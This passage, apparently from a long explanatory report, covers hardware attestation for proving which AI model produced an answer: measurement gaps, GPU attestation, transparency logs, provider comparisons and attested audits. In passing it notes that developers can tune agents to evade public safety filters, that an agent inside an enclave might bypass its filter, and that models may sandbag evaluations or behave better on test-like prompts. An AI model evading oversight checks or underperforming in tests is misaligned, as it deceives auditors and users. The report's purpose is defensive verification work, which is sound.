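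The other shortcut uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until one remains, to cover many answers with one quote. Suppose four customers receive answers A, B, C and D. The program hashes each answer, combines the hashes of A and B, combines those of C and D, and then combines the two results into a single root, which the chip signs. The customer who received C also gets the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. With these and answer C, the customer can recompute the root and check the signature without seeing anyone else's text.

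### One answer, field by field

Suppose the hospital's contract requires Qwen3.8-27B at 16-bit precision and a signed record for each answer. The record for the doctor's paragraph might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened).

| Field | Value | What the hospital compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Program measurement (m) | 5e90…c7 | The published measurement of the serving program |
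| Weights hash | 7c1e…a4 | The hash of the public Qwen3.8-27B files |
| Precision | 16-bit | The contract |
| Instructions hash | b233…09 | The hash that the company registered in advance |
| Question hash | 40da…5b | The hospital's copy of the question |
| Answer hash | e817…f0 | The paragraph the doctor received |
| Nonce | 81f4…2d | The number the hospital sent |
| Time | 3 December, 14:07 | The hospital's own log |

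The quote contains m, the nonce and a commitment d. In this version, d is a hash of all the other fields, so if any of them were changed after the chip signed, they would no longer match d.

If someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" before the answer reaches the doctor, the answer hash no longer matches. If the company loads a 4-bit file instead of the original, the weights hash no longer matches. An old quote has the wrong nonce. If the company runs a program that signs any text it receives, the code measurement m is wrong.

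A server can load the genuine 16-bit file and then convert the weights to 4-bit precision. If the program hashes the weights before the conversion, the record contains the correct hash for a model that the server didn't run. Gloria Z warns that hashing too early in the loading process can miss relevant properties of the model. The record therefore needs a separate precision field, and the measured program must fill it in from the weights in use, because a label that the operator types in would be an unverified claim.

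The precision of a model's weights can change from one answer to the next. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes office computers that switch among 16-, 8-, 4- and 2-bit weights between batches of requests as the hardware heats up. A precision recorded only at startup could then be wrong for later answers. The paper also proposes a signed certificate for each answer that includes the precision used, a hash of the weights and the version of the software that ran the model.

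A company may shorten or clean up a prompt before the model receives it, so the record also needs to cover the original question. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar record for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. It contains one hash of the file the applicant submitted and another of the cleaned text prepared for the model. An auditor can then repeat the cleaning and check that nothing important disappeared. If the hospital's record had only a hash of the cleaned text, the hospital could not match it to the question the doctor typed.

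### Why the GPU needs its own attestation

The CPU's quote covers the confidential virtual machine, but most of the arithmetic behind the paragraph happens on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory and firmware. A hospital that checked only the CPU would have no evidence that a genuine GPU in confidential mode had done the work. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system, Hess and colleagues found that Meta had switched on confidential mode on its NVIDIA GPUs but never verified their attestation, so an insider could have substituted a device that recorded users' data. They rated the flaw as high severity, and Meta fixed it.

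An NVIDIA GPU measures its firmware and settings as it starts up and signs a report with a key that NVIDIA has certified. In Meta's current design, the confidential virtual machine fetches this report, compares it with reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes, and shuts down if they differ. Otherwise, the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine opens an encrypted channel for sending the weights and questions to the GPU.

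The customer can then rely on the CPU side's check of the GPU or verify the GPU's report directly. The WhatsApp app relies on the CPU's quote, which covers the code that checked the GPU, and the checks Meta lists for the app don't include one of the GPU's report. Duddu and He instead have the verifier follow both certificate chains, one to Intel and one to NVIDIA. Meta's approach is less work for a phone, but an auditor would probably prefer to examine both sets of evidence. Either way, the GPU's report identifies its firmware and configuration but not the model, so the hospital still needs the weights hash from the program on the CPU side.

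Attestation is harder when a model is too large for one GPU. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 54 GB and fits on the single 94 GB GPU that Duddu and He used. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 GB and would need at least nine such GPUs for the weights alone. Each GPU needs its own check, and so do the switches that connect them. Meta's software accepts only the switch and GPU firmware versions that the company has deployed in its data centers.

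GPUs that share a model also have to exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink, which NVIDIA's Hopper generation (including the H100) does not encrypt. Meta acknowledges that someone might intercept user data there, but argues that the link's speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment reduce the risk. It is evaluating newer hardware, such as Blackwell, that can encrypt the link. The hospital would have more reason to worry about alteration, because someone who could change the numbers on the link could in principle change the answer while every measurement still matched.

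A service may also spread its work over several machines. A phone running WhatsApp checks only the front-end machine, which then uses the same protocol to check the servers that run the models, so the phone relies on the front end to apply the right policy. The audit found that phones and servers didn't check which section of the public register a measurement came from, so they could have accepted software registered only in an unmonitored test log, or a machine meant for a different task. Meta corrected this as well.

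### What the measurement leaves out

If a measurement omits a component that affects the machine's behavior, a dishonest operator can change that component while every hash and signature remains valid. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for an attested system to fail.

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent most of February 2025 on the WhatsApp audit, with full access to Meta's source code and machines. They reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two of the eight were clear cases of incomplete measurement. The protected machine loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement, and it accepted unmeasured tables describing the available hardware. An insider at Meta could have used either flaw to compromise the machine while its attestation still verified as valid.

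Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain and uses a custom bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) to check the hardware tables. Another high-severity finding was that WhatsApp's app accepted the firmware's own report of its patch level, so a machine with old, vulnerable firmware could have passed as up to date. The app now reads the patch level from AMD's certificate.

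The audit was about privacy, but most of these flaws would also matter to the hospital, because code that can copy a user's messages to an outsider can also send the question to another model. One issue that the auditors rated as low severity might be more serious for the hospital than for a WhatsApp user. When Meta registered a folder of weights or prompts, its hash covered the contents of the files but not their names, so someone could rename the files to make the system use one in place of another without changing the hash.

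Meta had not fixed this by August 2025. It replied that such files cannot contain code that runs on the protected machine, and that its internal reviews and access controls make the attack harder to carry out. This reply addresses malicious code, but a hospital that pays for particular weights also needs to know that the server didn't load a different file from the same folder.

Even a complete measurement describes the software only as it was when the machine loaded it. An attacker who later took over the kernel could alter programs that the hardware had already measured. When Meta proposed to run its applications in containers, which are packages that share one operating system, the auditors similarly warned that a malicious application could break out of its container and generate attestations with false container measurements. Meta has since adopted containers, and its system checks that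 each one appears in the public register before loading it, as the auditors had recommended. This should keep out unregistered software, but an attacker could still exploit a security hole in a registered application to falsify measurements.

By launch, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The other eight were of low severity or informational. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in how Meta built the system, not in the underlying hardware model, and expects other companies to repeat them. Meta paid for a long review by specialists, which a small AI company might not do. A customer of such a company would have good reason to ask what its measurement covers and who has checked it.

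### What to compare the hash with

Suppose the record contains a measurement of 5e90…c7 and the company has published the source code of its serving program. The hospital still has to check that this code produces that measurement. It can do so directly if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The hospital's verifier would compile the code, compute the resulting program's measurement and compare it with the one in the record.

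Full reproducibility is uncommon, because compilers and libraries differ between machines, and builds often include details such as the date. Meta's system was not fully reproducible. Hess and colleagues found that the company compiled one startup component by hand and stored the result internally. They believed that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would be highly unlikely to discover. Anyone checking the compromised program would still have seen a valid, registered hash.

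Meta responded with automatic builds that record which source produced each program, and the auditors counted the issue as partly resolved. Gloria Z describes a similar alternative where an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, builds the program and signs a statement linking it to its source. The hospital then has to trust that service, which is better than trusting one engineer at the company under suspicion.

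The hospital also needs reference values, the published measurements and hashes that it compares with the record. If the company can issue and revise these values as it likes, it can approve whatever it is running. In Bicakci's design, when the agency adopts the policy, it signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring criteria, prompt and software. It then publishes the list, so it cannot quietly change the approved version after an applicant complains. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because the agency has a conflict of interest.

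Companies usually publish such values in a transparency log, a public record that they can add entries to but should not be able to remove entries from. A log makes it risky to prepare a special version for one customer, because that version's hash would have to appear publicly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs the log for WhatsApp, and the app rejects software without a signed proof of registration. Registrations expire after weeks for the base system and after months for models. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours so that a server cannot keep using a registered version with a known flaw.

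A log can have weaknesses of its own. Hess and colleagues noted that WhatsApp's log didn't link each entry to the previous ones. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show different histories to different people, and an investigator would have to compare every entry to notice. The auditors suggested including a hash of the previous state in each new entry, or using a Merkle tree. Meta promised cryptographic checks in a later version, but in October 2026 it still described the log as "a simple log maintained by a third party".

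For an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8-27B, the hospital can download the files from the developer and hash them itself. It cannot do this for a closed model. Meta, for example, registers the hashes of WhatsApp's models and prompts but keeps the files private, so outsiders can check that a server is using a registered model but not what that model is. The hospital can still record the weights hash when it tests a closed model. A matching hash on the doctor's paragraph then shows that the test results apply to the weights that produced it.

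## Who offers attested AI answers, and what do they cost?

Several large companies now run AI models on attested hardware, but they built these services to keep users' questions private, which requires different evidence from proving where an answer came from. Before sending a patient's details, the hospital has to know that no program on the machine will copy them elsewhere. To show later where the doctor's paragraph came from, it needs a hash of the weights and a signature that covers the answer. A service can omit both and still protect privacy, because substituting a cheaper model doesn't in itself expose users' questions.

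### Services built into phones and apps

In 2024 Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described a system for requests too complex for the model on a user's device. The system ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google Cloud, on Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the confidential virtual machine.

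For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires software attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. This makes it harder for the chip maker to forge quotes, because it would need both vendors' keys. Apple devices trust only software Apple has approved, and the company promises to publish every binary (compiled program) and give researchers access to live machines, so outsiders can study the code. The June announcement doesn't mention publishing or registering the model weights, and it describes no signed record of individual answers.

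Google's equivalent runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the user's device checks the attestation of a front-end server, which then connects to the servers that run the model. Google publishes hashes of the server programs. However, the servers behind the front end must match reference values that Google keeps internally, and when the document appeared, Google planned to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

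For now, users of Google's Private AI Compute depend largely on auditors. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 21 person-days reviewing the system's architecture and another 64 reviewing selected components. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify. Pogorelec (2026) reports that Google also plans to add a memory that follows users across devices. Answers would then depend on stored material as well as the question, so a full provenance record would also have to include a hash of that material.

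Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp comes closest to recording individual answers. Users can turn on transparency reports, which are off by default, and export a file that contains the request, the response and the attestation of every protected machine involved. The user's phone can confirm that the response came through an encrypted connection to an attested machine. But the hardware's signature covers the connection and the software, not the response, so someone who receives the exported file can't tell whether the user edited the response.

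The file can also lack the original input, because Meta redacts messages that are no longer available. Some answers draw on web searches, for which the model can send up to five queries per prompt, each of at most 100 characters, to search companies outside the protected system. Attestation doesn't cover how those companies produced their results.

Meta has since extended the system to Incognito Chat, which launched in May 2026 (Reuters, *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*). Incognito Chat messages disappear by default, which is good for privacy but leaves the user with no text to compare with an attestation.

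The companies' own documents support the following comparison.

| Service | Protection of data | Code | Weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Device trusts only approved software | Binaries published | Not mentioned | No signed record described |
| Google | Device checks the front end, and Google checks the rest | Hashes published, with source open to auditors | Not mentioned | No signed record described |
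| Meta | Phone checks the front end against a public log | Binaries open to eligible researchers | Hash logged, file private | Exported beside the attestation, but not signed |

### Services a hospital could buy

All three serve features of their owners' apps and devices, so the hospital would need another provider. One option is Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own models. Its Model Vault service gives each customer a separate installation and uses confidential computing to keep both Cohere and the cloud company from seeing the data. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere plans to release the full serving software as open source so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. After the release, the hospital's verifier could also check whether the software hashes the weights.

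Smaller companies compete on how much a customer can check. At Tinfoil, an automated build on GitHub turns each release into a machine image and publishes the expected measurements in a public log. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company cannot change the code without changing the measurements. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as other providers that use TEEs to set themselves apart. He points out that if auditors keep the public logs and certificates, they can later establish which code ran on a given day. The hospital would need that evidence if a dispute over a dose arose months afterwards.

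One journaling app makes particularly strict checks. It normally runs a small model on the user's computer, but for older computers the company rents out the same model on confidential machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before sending anything, the app verifies the processor's signed report, the GPU's evidence, and a fresh statement of what the machine started up with. If any check fails, it sends nothing. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the expected values are compiled into the open-source app. The company therefore can't change what the app accepts without visibly shipping a new release to everyone.

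The hospital could also build its own service on confidential machines, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out. It could download Qwen3.8-27B, hash the files, and run them with a program that signs each answer as described earlier. The hospital would then control the code, the weights and the record, and the attestation would protect it against the cloud operator. This probably gives the most complete provenance available in late 2026, but it requires engineers and works only for models whose weights the hospital can obtain.

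### A design for closed models

The developer of a closed model won't give its weights to a hospital, and may not want to show them to a cloud company either. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describe a design for this situation. The design assumes that the model's owner, the user and the cloud company don't trust one another.

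The owner encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud. A program then starts inside a TEE and sends its attestation to a separate key service. The service checks that the program is approved and returns the decryption key in a form that only this program can read. The program decrypts the weights and loads the model. The user can check the same kind of attestation and encrypt the question so that only this program can read it.

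The paper describes two ways to include the AI chip, or accelerator. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE and can attest to its own state. The decryption key may exist only inside the accelerator, in which case the CPU passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, much as WhatsApp's servers do.

The second approach is for accelerators without these features. The CPU's TEE controls the accelerator, either through hardware rules that block all other access or by treating the whole virtual machine as protected. Data then travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and according to the paper, the approach "is not airtight". It is also weaker for provenance, because an accelerator that can't attest to itself gives the hospital no direct evidence that it is genuine.

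In both approaches, the program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that can serve many models, so its measurement doesn't identify the model. The key service can identify which weights it unlocked, but it is controlled by the model's owner, the party the hospital wants to check. The design could include a signed hash of the weights with each answer, but its purpose is to keep weights and data confidential.

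There is little sign that Anthropic has since deployed the design publicly. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post from about December 2025, said Anthropic was probably building such a system and put the probability at about 70% that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch one by mid-2027. In November 2026 Miller reported that OpenAI was testing private inference, but for Anthropic he cited only a white paper.

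The ordinary interfaces to the best-known closed models therefore still appear to lack attestation that customers can check. The underlying technology is no longer the obstacle. In *Beyond Training*, a September survey of twenty ways to govern deployed AI models, Ansari (2026) found commercial technology in production for fifteen, but cautioned that its availability doesn't make the resulting assurance complete.

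### Speed and price

Confidential mode should slow a GPU mainly when data enter or leave it, because the data must be encrypted in transit. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their working memory, so computation can run at nearly its usual speed. For Qwen3.8-27B, about 54 GB of weights have to cross the encrypted channel at startup, but a question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text. The slowdown should therefore be small for a service that keeps one model loaded and larger for one that often swaps models.

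Sellers' figures for the slowdown should be treated with caution. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Google claimed a "near-zero performance penalty". TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* repeats the claim without test results and notes that key security details are unpublished. A useful test would run the same model on the same chip with confidential mode on and off, with as many simultaneous users as the hospital expects.

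If confidential mode reduces the number of answers a machine can produce by a share s, it multiplies the hardware cost per answer by 1/(1 − s). For example, a hypothetical slowdown of 5% would add about 5.3% to the cost, and one of 20% would add 25%.

Even the larger figure would be small compared with the overhead of computing on encrypted data, which protects a question without trusted hardware. *OpenPcc* cites one such system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token paragraph would take 25 minutes.

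Staff time may cost more than the slowdown, especially for a small provider. NCC Group's listed work on Google's system came to 85 person-days, and the Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's system took several weeks. The provider also has to keep checking its software after an audit.

### Why providers may decline

A provider might object that attestation would expose its serving software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that everyone involved must be able to audit the protected program's source code, and a company whose low prices depend on clever serving software may not want to show it. Secrecy is a weaker objection for the weights, because a hash reveals nothing useful about a model's contents. However, a published weights hash changes whenever the model does, so customers would notice unannounced updates.

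Frequent updates are a burden too. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to the drivers or the inference server alters the measurements, and someone has to record and approve the new ones before the production keys become available again. The same guidance calls for disabling remote login, which engineers would normally use to investigate a fault. Meta releases a new base image every week and lets only approved kinds of log entry leave the protected machines. A large company can automate this work, but every urgent fix may take longer at a small one.

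Attestation would also make it harder to move requests between models, because a signed weights hash would show each switch to a cheaper or less busy model. An honest provider could list every model that contributed to an answer, including in a system like Meta's, where a coordinating program combines results from several models. Like the dishonest resellers, a provider that profits from undisclosed switching would still have reason to refuse attestation.

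Few customers seem to be asking for attested answers. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, and Miller estimates that at most 0.5% of them go through TEE-based providers. Hospitals and banks may buy elsewhere, so the figure could understate demand from the customers who care most. Providers have other reasons to adopt the hardware, since it can protect their weights from theft and attract regulated customers who would otherwise keep their data in-house. But these are benefits of confidentiality, which doesn't require signing the answers.

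Most customers rely on contracts instead. A common term is "zero data retention", in which the provider promises not to keep prompts or answers. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) distinguishes this from "zero operator access", in which the hardware prevents the provider's staff from seeing the data. A customer can check zero operator access through attestation but has to trust the provider on zero data retention.

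In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several inference providers, including on requests marked for zero retention. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), OpenRouter then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The disconnection doesn't establish where any data leaked, and none of these reports concerns model substitution. But customers who sent data to those 125 endpoints relied on a promise they couldn't check, and without attestation they also can't check which model they are using.

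## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

Suppose the hospital finds a provider that signs every answer, and every field in the record for the doctor's paragraph matches. The hospital knows which program ran, which weights it loaded and what text came out. It still doesn't know whether the program works properly or whether the dose is right. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A bad program has a hash too, so a match is reassuring only if someone has examined the code.

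Claims about how a company trained its model have the same limit. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Attestation can confirm that a company used a particular program for differentially private training. If that program contains a mistake, a model trained on patients' records may still leak them, even though the attestation is valid.

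### How a valid record can mislead

The most ordinary problem is a bug in the measured code. If the serving program cuts off long questions, it could drop the last line of the doctor's question, which says the patient has kidney disease. The model would then recommend a dose for someone with healthy kidneys, while the record would still show the right program, the right weights and the full question.

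Auditors are more likely to find such bugs when the attested program is short. Xie and colleagues built a router, a program that forwards an AI agent's requests to model companies. Its TEE contains only the 851 lines of code that handle the text. When they planted ten faults in that code, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Software that serves a large model is far longer, so the result is encouraging mainly for small components. Trail of Bits also recommends testing what happens when one part of a system misbehaves, and believes such tests could have caught many of the flaws in WhatsApp's system.

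A component may also load after the hardware takes its measurement. In WhatsApp's case this was an oversight, but Jin and colleagues do it deliberately in their system for proving that an AI agent ran behind a safety filter. The hardware measures the filter and the program around it. The developer's agent loads afterwards, so its instructions can stay secret. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may get around the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest that developers supply only text instructions, which can't run as code.

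A valid attestation also doesn't prove what an outside service did, because a quote covers only the machine that produced it. The router that Xie and colleagues built can show that it passed on a model company's answer unaltered, but their design assumes that the company and its model can be trusted. If the company substituted a cheaper model, the router would still pass on that model's answer unaltered.

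A model can be wrong even if the hardware measures every component and all of them work. Bicakci makes this point about AI-assisted grant evaluation, where a poorly trained model, applied consistently, produces poor scores with valid attestations. If the scoring criteria favor a certain style of proposal, attestation shows only that the agency applied them to everyone. A model can also pick up biases about institutions or languages from its training data, and running it securely doesn't remove them. Bicakci therefore wants separate audits of the model and a human panel that makes the final decision. The doctor's paragraph also needs a separate check of this kind.

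### An experiment with an attested safety filter

Attesting a program that checks the answers can narrow the gap. Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies to people on messaging platforms. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The measured program intercepted the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applied one of two open-source filters. Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion weights, labels text as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

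The attestation exposed all 210 of the alterations described earlier, to the filter's code, the quote and the agent's response.

The protection caused a noticeable but tolerable slowdown. The filters took 28% to 30% longer than on an ordinary machine, and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer. In the slower of the two sets of tests, a response took 2.8 seconds on average instead of 2.1. Producing the quote added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole software environment in memory.

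The filter itself did much worse. On unsafe text, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the texts it flagged really were unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe texts. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. Loki did better at finding false claims, with an F1 score of 0.76, but it missed 19% of them and wrongly flagged 39% of the true ones.

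Suppose that 200 of an agent's 10,000 answers are unsafe and that Llama Guard 3 performs as it did in the experiment. It would block 108 of the unsafe answers and let 92 through. It would also block about 1,080 of the 9,800 safe answers, since it wrongly flagged 11% of safe texts. About 1% of the answers that passed would be unsafe, compared with 2% before filtering. From a valid attestation that the filter ran, a user could therefore infer that the risk had roughly halved.

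That estimate assumes nobody is trying to evade the filter. Users can verify the filter because its code is public, but a dishonest developer can also study the code and practice getting bad answers past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users with false advice. They warn that proof of a guardrail (their term for the filter) "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They recommend that users insist on filters that the research community has tested and regards as best practice, since most users will not evaluate the code themselves.

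The experiment also had two of the gaps described above. Both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services, with Llama Guard 3 accessed through the gateway OpenRouter. The quote therefore identified the code that sent text to Llama Guard 3, but not the weights that classified the text. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services. Running Llama Guard 3 on an attested GPU would remove most of that doubt, but would cost more.

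The other gap is that an attestation may cover an answer but not the question. In a demonstration on the messaging platform Telegram, a user asked an agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advised against it and offered an attestation, but the signed data in that version left out the question. This mattered little there because the answer repeated the question's details. But a signed "Yes, that dose is safe" would be dangerous if someone could attach it to a question about a different drug.

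### Attaching a test score to the model

The main response to these limits is to test the model in advance and link the results to its later answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Suppose the developer of a closed model wants to sell it to the hospital, and an independent auditor has a secret set of questions about drug doses. The developer won't share the model's weights, and the auditor won't share the questions because the developer could train the model on them.

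They can meet inside a TEE that neither controls. It starts from a published software image, creates an encryption key, and provides a quote that covers the key. The developer and the auditor each check the quote. The developer then sends the encrypted weights M, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program C and test data D. The program inside the TEE decrypts all three and runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops a malicious model or test program from interfering with the measurements. It releases a single overall score R, and the hardware signs a record that connects the score to what produced it:

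A₁ = Sign(Hash(M), Hash(C, D), R)

A public log stores this record. When the doctor later sends a question p, another TEE loads the model and compares its hash with the one in A₁. If they differ, it shuts down. Otherwise it runs the model and returns the answer x with a second record:

A₂ = Sign(Hash(M), p, x, R)

The hospital can now check that the paragraph came from the model that earned the score R, without seeing the weights or the test questions.

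Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on general knowledge, summarizing and toxic content. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they used a 4-bit quantized version of the model. For comparison, they ran that version on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
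|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave would take almost three minutes to generate a 300-token paragraph. By the prices in the table, it costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's headline figure for the prototype is 21.7 times, but that ratio fits the ordinary processor. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on attested GPUs to have an overhead as low as fivefold.

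The design lets a developer test a small, quantized copy of a model and then sell the full model. A separate attestation shows that the copy was made by quantizing the full model, so the developer can't test an unrelated one, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike. In a comparison outside the enclave, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. Those numbers are close, but with 12 toxic answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. A hospital would do better to insist on a test of the exact weights it will use.

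*Laminator* had earlier applied linked records to small models. Duddu and colleagues wanted to make it possible to verify model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. One attestation connects a model's hash to its accuracy on a test set, and another connects the same hash to a question and an answer. Anyone holding both can conclude that the answer came from a model with that accuracy. The framework also covers fairness measures and the makeup of the training data.

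Attesting an accuracy test added at most 0.35% to the running time for models that classified census records, faces and film reviews. Producing a hardware quote for every answer added proportionally much more time. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to answer, and the attestation took another 30 milliseconds.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to large language models in *PAL\*M*, using an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They ran the unquantized 15 GB version of Llama-3.1-8B. With the test data in protected memory, attestation lengthened an MMLU test from 7.7 to 7.9 minutes. A single attested answer took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the system hashed the whole model first, but a session of 50 questions took only 256 seconds instead of 227. Confidential mode was on both with and without attestation, so these figures don't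 include any slowdown it causes.

Some datasets are too large for protected memory and have to stay on a disk that the operator controls. For these, *PAL\*M* hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together. The product is the same in any order, so the program can read the records in random order and still get a predictable final value. Each hash also includes the record's position, which exposes an operator who swaps one record for another. This method raised the time to run MMLU on the Llama model from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes.

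Auditors could treat private software in a similar way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a language model that runs inside a TEE, inspects a company's private agent code, and scores it for known vulnerabilities and possible backdoors. An attestation ties the score to the code's hash, which the company can publish without revealing the code. Every later attested output from that code can then be linked to the audit. The audit's usefulness depends on how many faults the reviewing model finds, and Xie and colleagues' results on 851 lines of code may not hold for a large agent.

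### Who judges the content?

A valid attestation doesn't prove that the test behind a signed score was accurate. The toxicity figures in *Attestable Audits* came from a small neural network that classified the answers. The attestation supports the claim that this classifier labelled 2.4% of the answers toxic. If the classifier misses half of all toxic text, the signed figure is half the true rate. The score therefore still depends on judging content, but during the test rather than when the doctor reads the paragraph.

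Moving the judgment lets an auditor spend weeks on a test and use specialists, which no hospital could do for every answer. But the resulting score is an average. A model that answers 98% of dosing questions correctly gets one in fifty wrong, and the record A₂ contains the same score whether a particular answer is right or wrong. The score also applies only to questions like those in the test. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but a good result on it is little evidence that a model can give the correct dose for a newborn with kidney disease.

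A provider might also choose which result to show. Besides the two 4-bit runs in the table, Schnabl and colleagues did a third on a larger ordinary processor, which scored 48.6% on MMLU. They attribute the differences among the three runs to the random choice of words. A provider that repeated the audit could therefore publish the 52.6% score with a genuine attestation and discard the 48.6% score. A log that recorded each audit when it began would reveal the discarded runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss the same risk for individual answers, where a provider could generate several and attest the most favorable. They suggest nonces that expire, or requiring an attestation of the whole conversation.

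A matching hash rules out a swap between the test and the sale, but the same weights can still behave differently in use. Schnabl and colleagues list models that intentionally underperform in evaluations among the problems that auditors face. A model could also behave better on prompts that look like a test than on a doctor's questions. Even an honest provider can change the model's behavior by adding hidden instructions after the audit. The hospital should therefore require the instructions used in the test to match those in the signed record.

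A developer can train on public test questions and earn a score that overstates the model's ability. If the questions are secret, though, the hospital sees only a hash and a score, and can't judge whether the questions resemble its own. *Laminator* relies on outside certifiers to vouch for a test set's quality, and *Attestable Audits* has the auditor agree on the test with a regulator. The hospital then has to trust these bodies as well as the chip maker. Sokolov writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", and the same seems true of attested audits, though trusting a regulator about a test is easier to justify than trusting a seller about its own product.

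A classifier used as a filter can check the doctor's own paragraph, which an advance test can't do, but a provider can switch it off to save money. Attestation can show that the filter ran. An auditor could also test the filter on medical answers, as with the model, so that the signed record included its miss rate on relevant text. The hospital would then know how many dangerous answers to expect after filtering, and could decide which answers a pharmacist should check.

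For agents that take actions, some of the judgment may be easier to automate. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes checking an agent's code and also attesting whether its observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it has permission to do. Checking that the hospital's agent orders at most 20 boxes of a drug is much easier than checking that a paragraph of advice is safe. This check would catch an agent that a hostile message had tricked into ordering 500 boxes, but not one that ordered 20 boxes of the wrong drug, unless someone had also written a rule against that.

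## How has hardware attestation been broken?

An attestation record is useful only if nobody can fake it. Since October 2025, university researchers have used less than $1,000 of equipment to steal attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They have also made both Intel and AMD processors sign false descriptions of the software they were running. These attacks require physical access to the server or control of its lowest layers of software. A company that runs its own servers has both kinds of access, which remote attackers usually lack.

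### Leaks and forgeries

Some attacks on a TEE let an intruder read the data inside it, while others let a false attestation pass. Both threaten patients' privacy, but if a technician at a cloud company only reads the doctor's question, the record of which model answered is usually still accurate. If the AI company can forge a quote, every field may match even though a different model wrote the paragraph.

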